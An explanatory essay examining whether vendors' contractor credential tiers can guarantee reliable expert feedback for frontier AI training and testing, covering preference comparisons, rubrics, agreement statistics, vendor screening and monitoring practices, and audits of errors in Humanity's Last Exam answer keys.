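# Can Contractor Credential Tiers Guarantee Reliable Expert Feedback for Frontier AI Models?

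## What expert feedback is and what a guarantee would have to mean

Expert feedback consists of the answers, comparisons, grades and grading criteria that people with professional or academic knowledge produce to train and test AI models. The companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, buy much of it from vendors. Vendors recruit physicians, lawyers, scientists and engineers as contractors, pay them by the hour or task, and sort them into credential tiers. A contractor's tier determines which tasks they see and what they earn, and can depend on degrees, licences, experience, entry tests and past scores. Work from a high tier usually costs more, presumably because buyers expect it to be more reliable.

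### One medical question, several products

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a sore knee while on warfarin, a blood thinner. Doctors usually advise against this because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and they commonly suggest paracetamol instead. A physician working as a contractor could turn this question into several kinds of feedback.

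The simplest form of expert feedback is a reference answer, the reply that an ideal chatbot would give. A laboratory can train a model to imitate it or use it as the answer key for a test. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human ones for imitation training, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Reference answers can also be used to write scoring criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to turn each reference answer in medicine and science into a list of 7 to 20 weighted items for scoring other answers. A mistake in a physician's reference answer could carry over into such a list.

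The physician could instead make a preference comparison: read two model answers and choose the better one. Say answer A warns against the combination and answer B calls ibuprofen fine with food. Contractors often record the choice on a scale, for instance five steps from "A much better" to "B much better", though Lambert notes that laboratories have typically reduced such scales to a plain win or loss before training. The comparison then helps to train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score r. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers A:

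P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to raise this probability for whichever answer the physician chose. The size of the correction is one minus the probability that the model had given to that answer. If r_A is 1.2 and r_B is 0.2, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning, so picking A moves the scores only a little further apart, while picking B by mistake moves them 2.7 times as far in the opposite direction. After training, the reward model scores new answers that no physician reads, and those scores steer the chatbot.

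The chosen answer can be wrong because, as Lambert points out, it only has to beat the other answer on the screen. If both answers recommended ibuprofen, the expert would still choose one of them.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each of which an answer either meets or fails. For the warfarin question the physician might give 8 points for advising against ibuprofen, 5 for naming bleeding as the reason, 4 for suggesting paracetamol or a call to the prescriber, and minus 8 for recommending an ibuprofen dose. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

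reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here w is a criterion's weight and s is the answer's score on it, which is 1 or 0 in this case. An answer that advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol, but gives no reason, earns 12 of the 17 points.

Physicians can grade answers criterion by criterion, and OpenAI's medical test HealthBench includes 60,896 of their grades, but a model often does the grading instead. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a test of the AI summaries in Google's search results, used GPT-4.1 to grade 41,180 rubric criteria, one request per criterion, and checked GPT-4.1 against a sample of the physicians' grades. A model can also grade answers during training. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run in which researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 320 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria, while a Google model did the grading. After training, 30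 of 81 answers to held-out prompts got a perfect score, up from 21.

A bad criterion does more damage than a bad comparison because it distorts the score of every answer to its question, each time the question comes up, while a bad comparison is one data point about one pair of answers.

### From laboratory to contractor and back

Crowd workers without special qualifications did much of this work at first. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reports that the vendor Scale AI first used a large number of contractors to label text and images, then gradually recruited better-paid people with doctorates and nursing degrees. OpenAI still wanted more expertise than Scale could supply, according to its spokesperson, and turned to newer vendors such as Mercor.

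The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke with dozens of these contractors for The Verge, according to Longreads. In passages quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, he writes that the older kind of grading had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so laboratories began paying professionals to write down what good work looks like. Models can write criteria too, but *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a benchmark that found a persistent gap between experts' rubrics and models' rubrics.

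Expert feedback is expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day.

bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls vendors "labor middlemen". According to Lambert, the laboratory and vendor first agree on a contract and long written instructions that cover corner cases. The vendor then delivers in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert adds that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer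 threatened legal or financial action.

Contractors see much less of the chain. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former journalist with the pseudonym Katya, joined a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and exhaustive lists of criteria, spending hours on each task. Reviewers further down the line then checked their work. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model the work was for. Her account appears in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Dzieza's feature. Reviewers may come from the same pool as the people they review, since a closed Mercor job listing, *Rubrics Writer / Auditor is no longer accepting applications*, combines writing and checking in one title.

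### What a tier might certify

Suppose the warfarin comparison reaches the laboratory with the label "physician, top tier". The label could mean that the person at the keyboard is the one who passed the screening (identity), that they know how warfarin interacts with painkillers (knowledge), or that they read both answers to the end before choosing (effort). It could also mean that they chose the better answer (correctness), which is what training the reward model requires.

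A medical degree is direct evidence only of knowledge. It is evidence that its holder once learned pharmacology, though perhaps decades ago and perhaps not the part a task requires. Confirming that the holder is the person using the account requires a separate identity check, and neither the degree nor that check is evidence of effort on the fortieth comparison in one evening. Past scores are more direct evidence of effort and correctness, but only on earlier tasks.

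Researchers on clinical reasoning use the term "case specificity" for the finding that performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites the original finding and a later study of 6,342 medical students, in which about 80% of the error variance was at the level of individual test items. This limits how well any rank given to a person can guarantee a single judgement.

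An example with invented numbers shows how the four claims combine. Suppose 97% of accounts are in the right hands, 95% of those people know the subject, 90% of those work carefully on a given task, and 90% of careful, informed judgements are right. Then about 83% of comparisons get careful, informed judgement, and 90% of those are right. The other 17% are guesses between two answers, so half of them are right. Overall accuracy is about 83%. If credentials guaranteed that every contractor knew the subject, accuracy would rise to about 85%, a gain of less than two percentage points, because most errors in this example have other causes. The gain would be much larger in a field where many contractors lacked the knowledge they claimed.

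### Agreement, kappa and accuracy

For many professional questions, no independent right answer is available, so researchers often measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people give the same item the same judgement.

Raw agreement can look better than it is. Say two physicians grade the same 100 answers against one criterion. Both mark "met" on 70 answers, both mark "not met" on 10, and they split on the remaining 20, ten each way. They agree 80% of the time. But each of them marks "met" on 80 answers, and two people who handed out marks at random at that rate would agree on "met" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and on "not met" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), or 68% in all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

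kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* describes kappa as the share of joint judgements in which raters agree after chance agreement is excluded. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item, but kappa was only 0.027 because almost all their answers were the same. Grades on medical rubrics are also uneven, though less so. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians marked 77% of HealthBench criteria as met, and two people grading at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

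The verbal label for a kappa value also depends on the scale used. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort rubric criteria into types, a version of kappa for several raters was 0.43. That is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale and "weak" on McHugh's. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* presents both scales side by side.

Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Scientific Content Analysis is a method for judging from a written statement whether its author is telling the truth. *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts* reports average kappas of 0.77 and 0.78 between raters who had learned to apply the same criteria, but those criteria could not separate true accounts from invented ones. Physicians who all learned from the same outdated guideline could likewise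 agree about a drug and be wrong.

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires a correct answer from a source other than that reviewer. *Determination of the Duplicated CYP2D6 Allele Using Real-Time PCR Signal*, a study of reviewers who interpret genetic test results, measures accuracy separately from consistency. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a reviewer correctly identified the duplicated gene variant, and kappa measures the reviewers' consistency.

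Agreement figures set a minimum for the error rate. When two physicians split on a criterion that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so the 20 splits above mean at least 20 wrong grades out of 200, or 10%. The true rate could be much higher, because two physicians can agree on a wrong grade. If both were wrong on all 80 answers where they agreed, the error rate would be 90%. Nobody expects a rate that high, but agreement figures alone cannot rule it out.

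### What "guarantee" could mean

For a credential tier to guarantee reliable feedback, there would have to be a known upper limit on its contractors' error rate for a given kind of task, and someone other than the vendor would have to be able to check that limit. For example, the vendor might guarantee that contractors in the tier pick the worse answer at most 5% of the time on questions about drug interactions. Contractors could still make mistakes, but the buyer would know the maximum rate to allow for.

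The claim has to specify the kind of task because a rank earned on heart disease may mean little for drug interactions. The outside check matters because the vendor is selling the work. The claim also has to define "error." When the task is to compare answers, an error can only mean choosing the one that is worse under the written instructions. If competent physicians would disagree even with those instructions in front of them, no one can put a limit on the error rate until someone decides what counts as a mistake.

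An auditor can establish a bound of this sort by testing a random sample of judgements, without considering the contractors' diplomas. If the auditor draws 59 judgements at random, has a trusted answer for each, and finds no mistakes, they can say with 95% confidence that the tier's error rate is below 5%. A tier with a true error rate of 5% would pass that test less than one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

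The claim that credentials raise average quality is much weaker than a guarantee. It may well be true, and the higher quality may be worth paying for even without a guarantee. Vendors' advertising supports at most this weaker claim. Scale AI's advertised figure of more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates", which Dzieza quotes, gives a headcount but no error rate. Suppose a top tier errs on 8% of comparisons and a general crowd on 15%. A laboratory then has good reason to prefer the top tier. But an 8% average could combine 2% on routine prescriptions with 30% on rare drug interactions, and a laboratory that has just bought a batch on rare interactions cannot learn of the higher rate from the tier.

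## How laboratories and vendors screen, rank and check experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of how a laboratory picks and checks experts. It describes an OpenAI test of 1,320 work assignments from 44 occupations. Nurses, lawyers, property brokers, engineers and others based the assignments on their own jobs. OpenAI built the test to measure models rather than train them, but it worked with vendors, and its screening steps look much like the ones vendors describe for their ordinary contractors.

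### How OpenAI recruited for GDPval and HealthBench

Applicants for GDPval needed at least four years of experience in the exact occupation and sector, plus a CV that showed recognition, promotions and management responsibility. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. The average expert had 14 years of experience, and every occupation had at least five experts.

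An acceptance rate depends heavily on who applies. For *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on video post-production, researchers accepted 20 of about 50 candidates, or 40%. Their experts could still be as good as OpenAI's, because an advert open to anyone attracts more unqualified people than a search within one small industry. Neither rate is evidence of how often the chosen experts make mistakes.

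For HealthBench, its medical test, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. That range suits a chatbot with users around the world, but it also means the label "physician" covers people who trained under different national guidelines and may prescribe different drugs for the same complaint.

OpenAI's models first checked each GDPval submission for missing files and for tasks that seemed to need only five minutes' work. Authors could ignore the models' suggestions. At least three people then reviewed each task. A generalist confirmed that it met the project's rules, and someone from the same occupation judged whether it was realistic and whether a colleague could complete it with the files provided. A third reviewer exchanged comments with the author until the task was good enough. Tasks received an average of five human reviews.

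Repeated review works best when reviewers miss different things. Suppose 20% of draft tasks contain a mistake, and two reviewers from the occupation each catch half of the mistakes. If each misses mistakes at random, 5% of tasks still contain one after both reviews. But if a quarter of the mistakes are ones the whole profession tends to make, so that neither reviewer notices them, and each catches a random half of the rest, nearly 9% of tasks still contain a mistake. Adding more reviewers from the same profession can't bring that figure below 5%. These numbers are invented, but any panel whose members trained in the same way has this problem.

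OpenAI also ranked its experts, all of whom had met the four-year minimum, by the quality of their work rather than by their degrees. At first its researchers read every task, picked experts whose tasks were consistently good, and trained them as reviewers. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who found and mentored more reviewers from the pool. The researchers kept checking tasks that reviewers had approved.

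This seems a better way to build a top tier than selecting people by their degrees. Its weak point is the first round of promotions. An AI researcher can tell whether a nursing task is clear and complete, but would probably miss a wrong dose in the nurse's reference answer. If some of the first reviewers wrote carefully but had gaps in their clinical knowledge, they then helped choose the rest.

Experts in each occupation gave the finished tasks an average quality rating of 4.55 out of 5 and judged about 89% of them well specified. These ratings don't measure the error rate, because a realistic, clearly written task can still have a wrong figure in its reference answer.

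### From CV to paid trial

Mercor, the vendor with some 30,000 contractors, describes almost every step of its process in help pages for them. When someone applies through LinkedIn, Mercor first compares their profile and CV with the role's requirements, then invites strong matches to continue.

The next step is an interview with an AI. According to Mercor's *AI Interview*, the software asks questions specific to the role for about 20 minutes, produces a transcript and evaluates the answers. Candidates must keep their whole face on camera, and some have to share their screen. If another role requires the same interview, the earlier result carries over.

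Mercor lets candidates retake an interview up to three times, which gives a weak candidate four chances to pass. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the candidate would have a 59% chance of passing at least once. Mercor asks candidates to save retakes for technical problems and shows hiring managers how many each person has used, which should reduce this risk if the managers check.

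Mercor calls this interview its "standard and only method for screening candidates", but many roles also have entry tests. Mercor's *Assessments* describes these tests as questions and exercises that mirror real projects. Candidates can submit most of them only once, and may not use AI unless the test allows it. Some tests block copying and pasting, but most have no strict time limit, so a candidate working at home could in principle look things up or ask a friend. Human reviewers may read the results.

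Test results also determine much of what a contractor gets to work on. According to Mercor's help pages, which do not describe numbered tiers, someone who passes a recommended test automatically becomes a candidate for new roles that use it, even without applying, and strong results make that person visible for more work. Two roles can weigh the same test differently. Mercor's matching system also marks people as prequalified based on earlier interviews and tests, and a hiring manager can then use that record to make an "Instant Offer".

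Reusing evaluation results saves time. *Mercor*, Kim's company profile for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, gives the example of a physician who passes an evaluation in diagnostic reasoning and does not have to requalify for each later project. This is a risk for the buyer because, given case specificity, a pass in one area is weak evidence that the physician will do well on a later project about drug interactions or children's doses.

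Some candidates also do a paid trial, which comes closest to the real job. Mercor's *Work Trials* describes a project-like task that typically takes four to six hours. The project lead reads the result and decides whether to make an offer. Mercor pays each person for only one trial, and can withhold the money if the work is incomplete or shows little effort. A trial can be a much better guide than a degree or a conversation to whether someone writes usable criteria. But when each task takes hours, the lead may see only two or three pieces of work, which is a small sample.

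Mercor used a shorter screening process when it built its own test. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts first had a 30- to 45-minute interview. Those who did well then took a paid one- to two-hour assessment in writing prompts and rubrics. Mercor gave priority to people with data labelling experience, which makes sense because writing a criterion that a stranger or a model can apply is a separate skill from practising law or medicine. An excellent cardiologist might write "shows good clinical judgement", which different graders would apply differently.

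*Xpertbench* (2026), another test of models on professional tasks, used a similar check on trial work. The researchers recruited people with at least three years of practice, about 61% of whom had ties to leading Chinese universities and research institutions. A senior annotator in the field read each trial submission and returned or rejected those that fell short. Experts whose work was weak or inconsistent did not make the final team.

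Scale AI's platform Outlier relies more on public evidence of a candidate's career. It compares candidates' claims with LinkedIn, looks for evidence of technical skills in GitHub, Google Scholar or an academic email address, and uses outside databases to confirm publications by people with doctorates. Candidates then take brief video tests in the skills they have listed, and Outlier advises them to list no more than ten. Outlier says the general sign-up, including the skill tests and an identity check, takes 30 to 90 minutes. Each project adds its own training. If all the tests fit into the sign-up time, someone who listed ten skills would have less than nine minutes for each.

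Outlier advertises more than 900,000 "verified experts" in 52 countries, and "verified" presumably refers to checks of this kind. These checks are reasonable evidence that a chemist with that name exists and has published, but a nine-minute video gives only limited evidence of how well the chemist grades chemistry answers.

Other vendors advertise similar methods. Kim mentions that Micro1 has an AI interviewer called Zara and that Turing uses AI to vet software developers. Handshake, which began as a job site for students, finds graduates through its university network and checks the quality of their data on its own platform. Surge AI has about a million annotators and advertises the quality of its data. GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rated answers from Google's AI, had an explicit credential tier of "super raters", who needed a master's degree or PhD.

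### Identity and background checks

Mercor has an outside company, Persona, confirm each contractor's identity before they start on a project. According to Mercor's *ID Verification*, contractors use their phone to photograph a passport, national ID card or driving licence, then record a short video of their face while turning it left and right. Persona rejects photos of an ID displayed on a screen. Contractors usually repeat the check each time they accept a new offer. The check is good evidence that the right person accepted the offer, but much weaker evidence that the same person is still doing the work weeks later.

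Mercor is inconsistent about what its separate background check covers. In its identity guide, Mercor describes the check as one of employment and education history, but *Background Checks* lists criminal records, sanctions lists, watchlists, lawsuits that suggest fraud or malpractice and, for finance and legal roles, professional disciplinary databases. The list has no step for confirming a degree, a medical licence or a previous job, although Mercor promises "credential" verification in its policy index.

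Mercor may confirm degrees in a step it does not describe there, or only for some projects. Licences should be easy to confirm, since many countries keep public registers of doctors and lawyers. But a buyer who takes "background check passed" to mean "medical degree confirmed" could be mistaken. A cleared check also remains valid for five years, and Mercor reuses it for new projects that require the same type of check. A lawyer disbarred in the second year could still count as cleared in the fifth, unless Mercor found out some other way.

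### Monitoring, review and removal

Once paid work begins, Mercor monitors the contractor's computer with a program called Insightful, which records working time, takes a few screenshots an hour and collects signals of activity, according to Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct*. Mercor looks for long idle periods with the timer running, work by someone other than the person it hired, text from banned AI tools, shared accounts, and people who run several accounts. Since July 17, 2026, it has blocked sign-ins through VPNs, which hide a user's location, with no individual exceptions.

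Penalties range from reduced pay to removal from a project and suspension from the platform. Before Mercor withholds pay, a person reviews the screenshots and activity logs, according to Mercor's *Time Tracking & Pay*, which protects contractors from a faulty algorithm. Monitoring gives the buyer fresh evidence of identity and effort every working hour, which degrees and identity checks do not, but it provides little evidence of correctness. A doctor who reads two answers carefully and chooses the worse one looks the same in a screenshot as one who chooses the better one.

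Reviewers are mostly responsible for catching wrong judgements. For its Productivity Index, Mercor had reviewers approve each prompt before the expert wrote a rubric, which a reviewer then checked. Reviewers could ask for changes or drop a prompt. Software based on language models gave experts immediate comments on their drafts. Mercor also kept in touch with the experts throughout the project and removed those who performed badly.

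Mercor later removed some criteria from those rubrics, although experienced professionals had written them and reviewers had approved them. The first version of the Index had about 29 criteria per case, and an extended version had about 15. Bencheck and colleagues attribute the fall partly to new cases with shorter rubrics and partly to the removal of "excess criteria" from the original cases. The removed criteria were not necessarily wrong, but Mercor decided that the test was better without them.

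Mercor had 256 bankers, consultants and lawyers from its marketplace write and review the tasks for a second test, which measures AI agents that work with files and software. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that these experts had an average of 12.9 years of experience. For 96 of the 480 tasks, Mercor also asked experts who had neither written nor reviewed the task to do it from scratch, a step that ordinary review lacks. Someone who has to produce the answer is more likely to notice a missing file or an unfair criterion than someone who only reads the finished task.

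Much less is public about the review of ordinary training data. A company has a strong reason to thoroughly check a test that bears its name, but a confidential batch of 10,000 comparisons may not get five reviews per item. One Mercor job advert is for someone to help hire and maintain a workforce of more than 30 auditors, and to design systems that evaluate both the auditors and the contractors. The advert probably describes only one team, with contractors in reviewer roles doing most of the checking, since a company-wide staff of that size would mean roughly one auditor for every thousand contractors.

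Experts can lose their contracts for poor work. Mercor's *Project Offboarding* lists missed deadlines, substandard work, and repeated revisions combined with poor communication as warning signs. A project lead may first set a "trial sprint", a short period with specific expectations, and end the contract if the work does not improve. The published rules give no numerical threshold for removal, such as a share of wrong answers, so the threshold presumably varies by project lead.

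iMerit's *Project Release and Termination* allows the vendor to remove an expert from a project because of "performance concerns", but removal does not necessarily prevent the expert from joining later projects. This is fair to experts, who may suit one task poorly and another well, but the next buyer may never hear about the first project.

### What each step tests

The table sets these steps against the four things a tier might certify: identity, knowledge, effort and correctness.

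| Step | Identity | Knowledge | Effort | Correctness | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV, LinkedIn and publications | Partly | Indirectly | No | No | Once, on entry |
| Government ID and selfie video | Yes | No | No | No | At most new offers |
| Criminal and regulatory check | No | No | No | No | Every five years |
| AI interview | Partly, by camera | Yes | No | No | Once, with up to three retakes |
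| Entry test | No | Yes | Partly | On test questions | Usually once |
| Paid trial | No | Yes | Yes | On trial tasks | Once |
| Monitoring software | Partly | No | Yes | No | While the timer runs |
| Review by other experts | No | Partly | Partly | In the reviewer's opinion | Throughout a project |
| Fresh attempt at a finished task | No | No | No | Yes, for the sample | Once, on 96 tasks |

The criminal check is meant to protect clients' secrets and money. It tests none of the four and has little to do with whether feedback is right. Most of the knowledge tests happen once, before the work begins. Only the last two rows are relevant to whether the work the buyer receives is correct, and the last one comes from a published test of 480 tasks.

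### The vendors' best case

Vendors have a good answer to the complaint that a candidate's degree proves little, which is that it only qualifies them for further checks. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, criticises employers who hire after a "vibes-based conversation" about where a candidate grew up in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, suggests giving people a project and grading it instead, and Foody calls that the cleanest way. He also says that models help Mercor notice when someone on the platform is tired or making little effort.

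Kim takes the argument further by treating a tier as an estimate that improves with every task. Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025, and it can use performance data from each placement to improve the next match. A physician might be admitted because of a medical degree, but after 300 reviewed comparisons the vendor would learn far more from the physician's record than from the name of the medical school. Someone with a modest CV could move up a tier, and a famous specialist who skims the answers would move down. Mercor also collects endorsements from colleagues in weekly surveys and at the end of projects.

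This is a strong argument, and OpenAI's promotion of its best task authors shows that a company can put it into practice. But it holds only if the recorded scores are accurate. When the scores come from reviewers, contractors rise by agreeing with them. The reviewers are probably right on most tasks, but when they are wrong, their scores push the best contractors down.

Foody says Mercor wants some agreement among the poets who grade a model's verse, but not too much, because a dissenting poet may have noticed something unusual. Similarly, a medical contractor who disagrees with the reviewer about warfarin might be careless or might be the only one who has read the latest guideline, and a score based on agreement treats both cases the same.

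Performance records also cover only past tasks, and Foody admits that predicting how someone will develop over six months is much harder than measuring what they can do now. Where a vendor has few reviewed comparisons, as it may for rare drug interactions, it would again base its estimate largely on the expert's degree.

The most useful evidence for the vendors' case would be error rates by tier, ideally over time. None of the companies above has published these alongside its claims. Mercor says on a recruitment page that it is training models to predict job performance "better than a human can", but gives no error rate with the claim. OpenAI has released quality ratings for GDPval and the 71% rate at which its graders agreed with each other, but neither is an error rate.

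Mercor had experts redo 96 tasks, and the result is the closest thing to a vendor's published error rate. Vidgen and colleagues found a minor problem with the prompt, the rubric or the task's descriptive data in 10% of them, even though people with years of experience at leading firms had already reviewed all the tasks in several rounds. If the 96 tasks were a random sample, the true rate is plausibly between about 5% and 18%.

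Mercor deserves credit for checking and for publishing the result. The figure includes problems with descriptive data, so it isn't the share of wrong answers, and the paper calls all of the problems minor. Mercor then applied the same fixes to the rest of the dataset, but the paper does not report what share of tasks still had a problem afterwards. The exercise also showed that the experts overestimated how long tasks take. They had estimated 1.70 hours for an average task in the sample, about 24% more than the 1.37 hours their colleagues needed.

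The same paper gives a much more precise error rate for a model grader. Mercor used a Google model to grade the agents' work, and compared 747 of its grades with those of experts who could not see them. The grades differed in 11 cases, or 1.5%. Treating 1.5% as the model's error rate assumes that every expert grade was correct.

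## Audits of questions and answers written by experts

Mercor's recheck covered only 96 tasks, and Mercor ran it on its own product. Other researchers have rechecked a much larger set of expert work, the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests what models know at the edge of academic research. Each question has a short, definite answer, so another expert can work it out independently and compare the result with the author's answer key. Checking a preference comparison this way is much harder.

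### Who wrote Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, organised the exam with the vendor Scale AI. According to their paper in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or graduate degree holders, so they would probably qualify for a high tier at any vendor. They also gave their names and affiliations, so wrong answers could hurt their reputations.

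The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Questions got that far only if the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, failed to answer them correctly. Every model had to fail a short-answer question, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. A model failed if its answer differed from the question author's. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.

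Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the remaining questions. Each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the author improve it, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection. But the reviewers mostly checked whether a question met the guidelines. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they did not have to verify an author's solution if that would take more than five minutes. Few graduate-level solutions can be verified that quickly, so for many questions the author was probably the only person who had worked through the answer before the exam's later audits.

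### FutureHouse's check and the organisers' reply

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse checked them using its literature-search agent, Crow, and independent specialists. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a figure slightly below 30% and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

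An answer that contradicts a published paper may still be right, since the paper could be mistaken or out of date. The organisers replied in Nature that experts who reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule the organisers considered close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer, and the others had missed it. The organisers also thought some outside reviewers had misread multiple-choice questions that ask only for the most plausible option.

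These are good reasons to use several reviewers. But the lower figure has its own bias, because the organisers let authors defend their answers, and authors have prizes and a publication at stake. The true error rate for that subset could well lie between the two estimates.

Some questions draw on the contributors' own experiments, and the organisers also say in the reply that outside reviewers often find such answers difficult to verify. Yet the same paper describes every answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If only the author can confirm an answer, a buyer would have to trust the author's credentials, and no second expert could check whether that trust was justified.

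The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. To get this figure, they had students from top US universities solve samples of questions in full. Organisers, authors and auditors then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The Nature paper gives 200 questions as the size of each sample, while Phan and colleagues had given 300. The organisers used the first round to remove or revise questions with similar problems, so the 15.4% is the rate after one clean-up.

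### How HLE-Verified sorted all 2,500 questions

In February 2026, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026), a review of the entire exam. In the first of two stages, they decided whether each question could be kept exactly as published. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the author's explanation separately. Several models then attempted each question eight times each, which showed where strong models repeatedly disagreed with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts made the final decision, passing an item only if there was positive evidence that the question and answer were sound. Only 668 items, or 27%, passed.

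In the second stage, two outside teams independently proposed corrections that kept each question's original purpose, models generated others, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could establish a correct answer. They revised 1,143 items (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) stayed uncertain because experts could not agree, the question needed an unusual assumption, or the reviewers lacked the specialist knowledge to settle it.

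The 73% figure covers defects in questions and explanations as well as in answer keys. Zhai and colleagues list 19 types of defect: five in the question, ten in the explanation and four in the answer. Some make an item useless for testing, such as a missing condition that leaves the problem without a unique solution. Others are minor, such as faulty notation or a redundant step in the author's reasoning. In computer science, notation and formatting problems made up 95% of the defects in question wording. Mistakes in an explanation don't affect a model's score under the usual marking method, which uses only the question and the final answer.

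The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions affected marking. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, but about 10 points on the text-only exam as a whole. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation for the other six models in the results table gives 24% to 29%. So roughly a quarter of the questions needed a correction to the wording or answer key, not counting faults that may remain among the uncertain items.

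Some corrections are hard to dispute. One question described a patient with complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that moves most of the eye muscles. The answer key listed the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. The reviewers changed this to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

A question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it piece by piece, is more debatable. The author asked how often the second model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The answer key gave a rate slightly below 100%, because graphics chips can produce tiny numerical differences between the two steps. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory. But an engineer who measured the rate on real hardware might have sided with the author, and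 I suspect both experts would have accepted a question that specified whether it meant the theoretical or the measured rate.

Alibaba recruited the reviewers, mostly researchers with master's degrees or doctorates, through two outside suppliers. The audit therefore used credentialed experts, hired much as AI laboratories hire theirs, to check the work of other credentialed experts. The reviewers also saw models' answers, so it is less surprising that models scored better against the revised answer keys. GPT-5.2's score on the changed questions rose from 14% to 52%, but part of that gain could come from reviewers accepting models' mistakes.

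### The physics audits

A Yale-led team went further in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked why models scored poorly on physics tests when physicists found them very capable in their work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, scored only 47% on HLE's text-only physics questions.

The team gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of these 202 questions and examined the 98 for which the marking system rejected every attempt. Physics PhD students concluded that 86 of the 98 had a faulty question or answer key. In four more, the marking system had failed to recognise the model's correct answer. The model was wrong on the remaining eight.

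One wrong answer key can be recognized without a physics degree. The question asked for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, which can never be negative, but the key gave −√2. According to the student who reviewed it, the question's author had the right algebraic expression but made a mistake in the final arithmetic, which should have given 2 − √2. A reviewer could have rejected the answer from the minus sign alone in well under five minutes.

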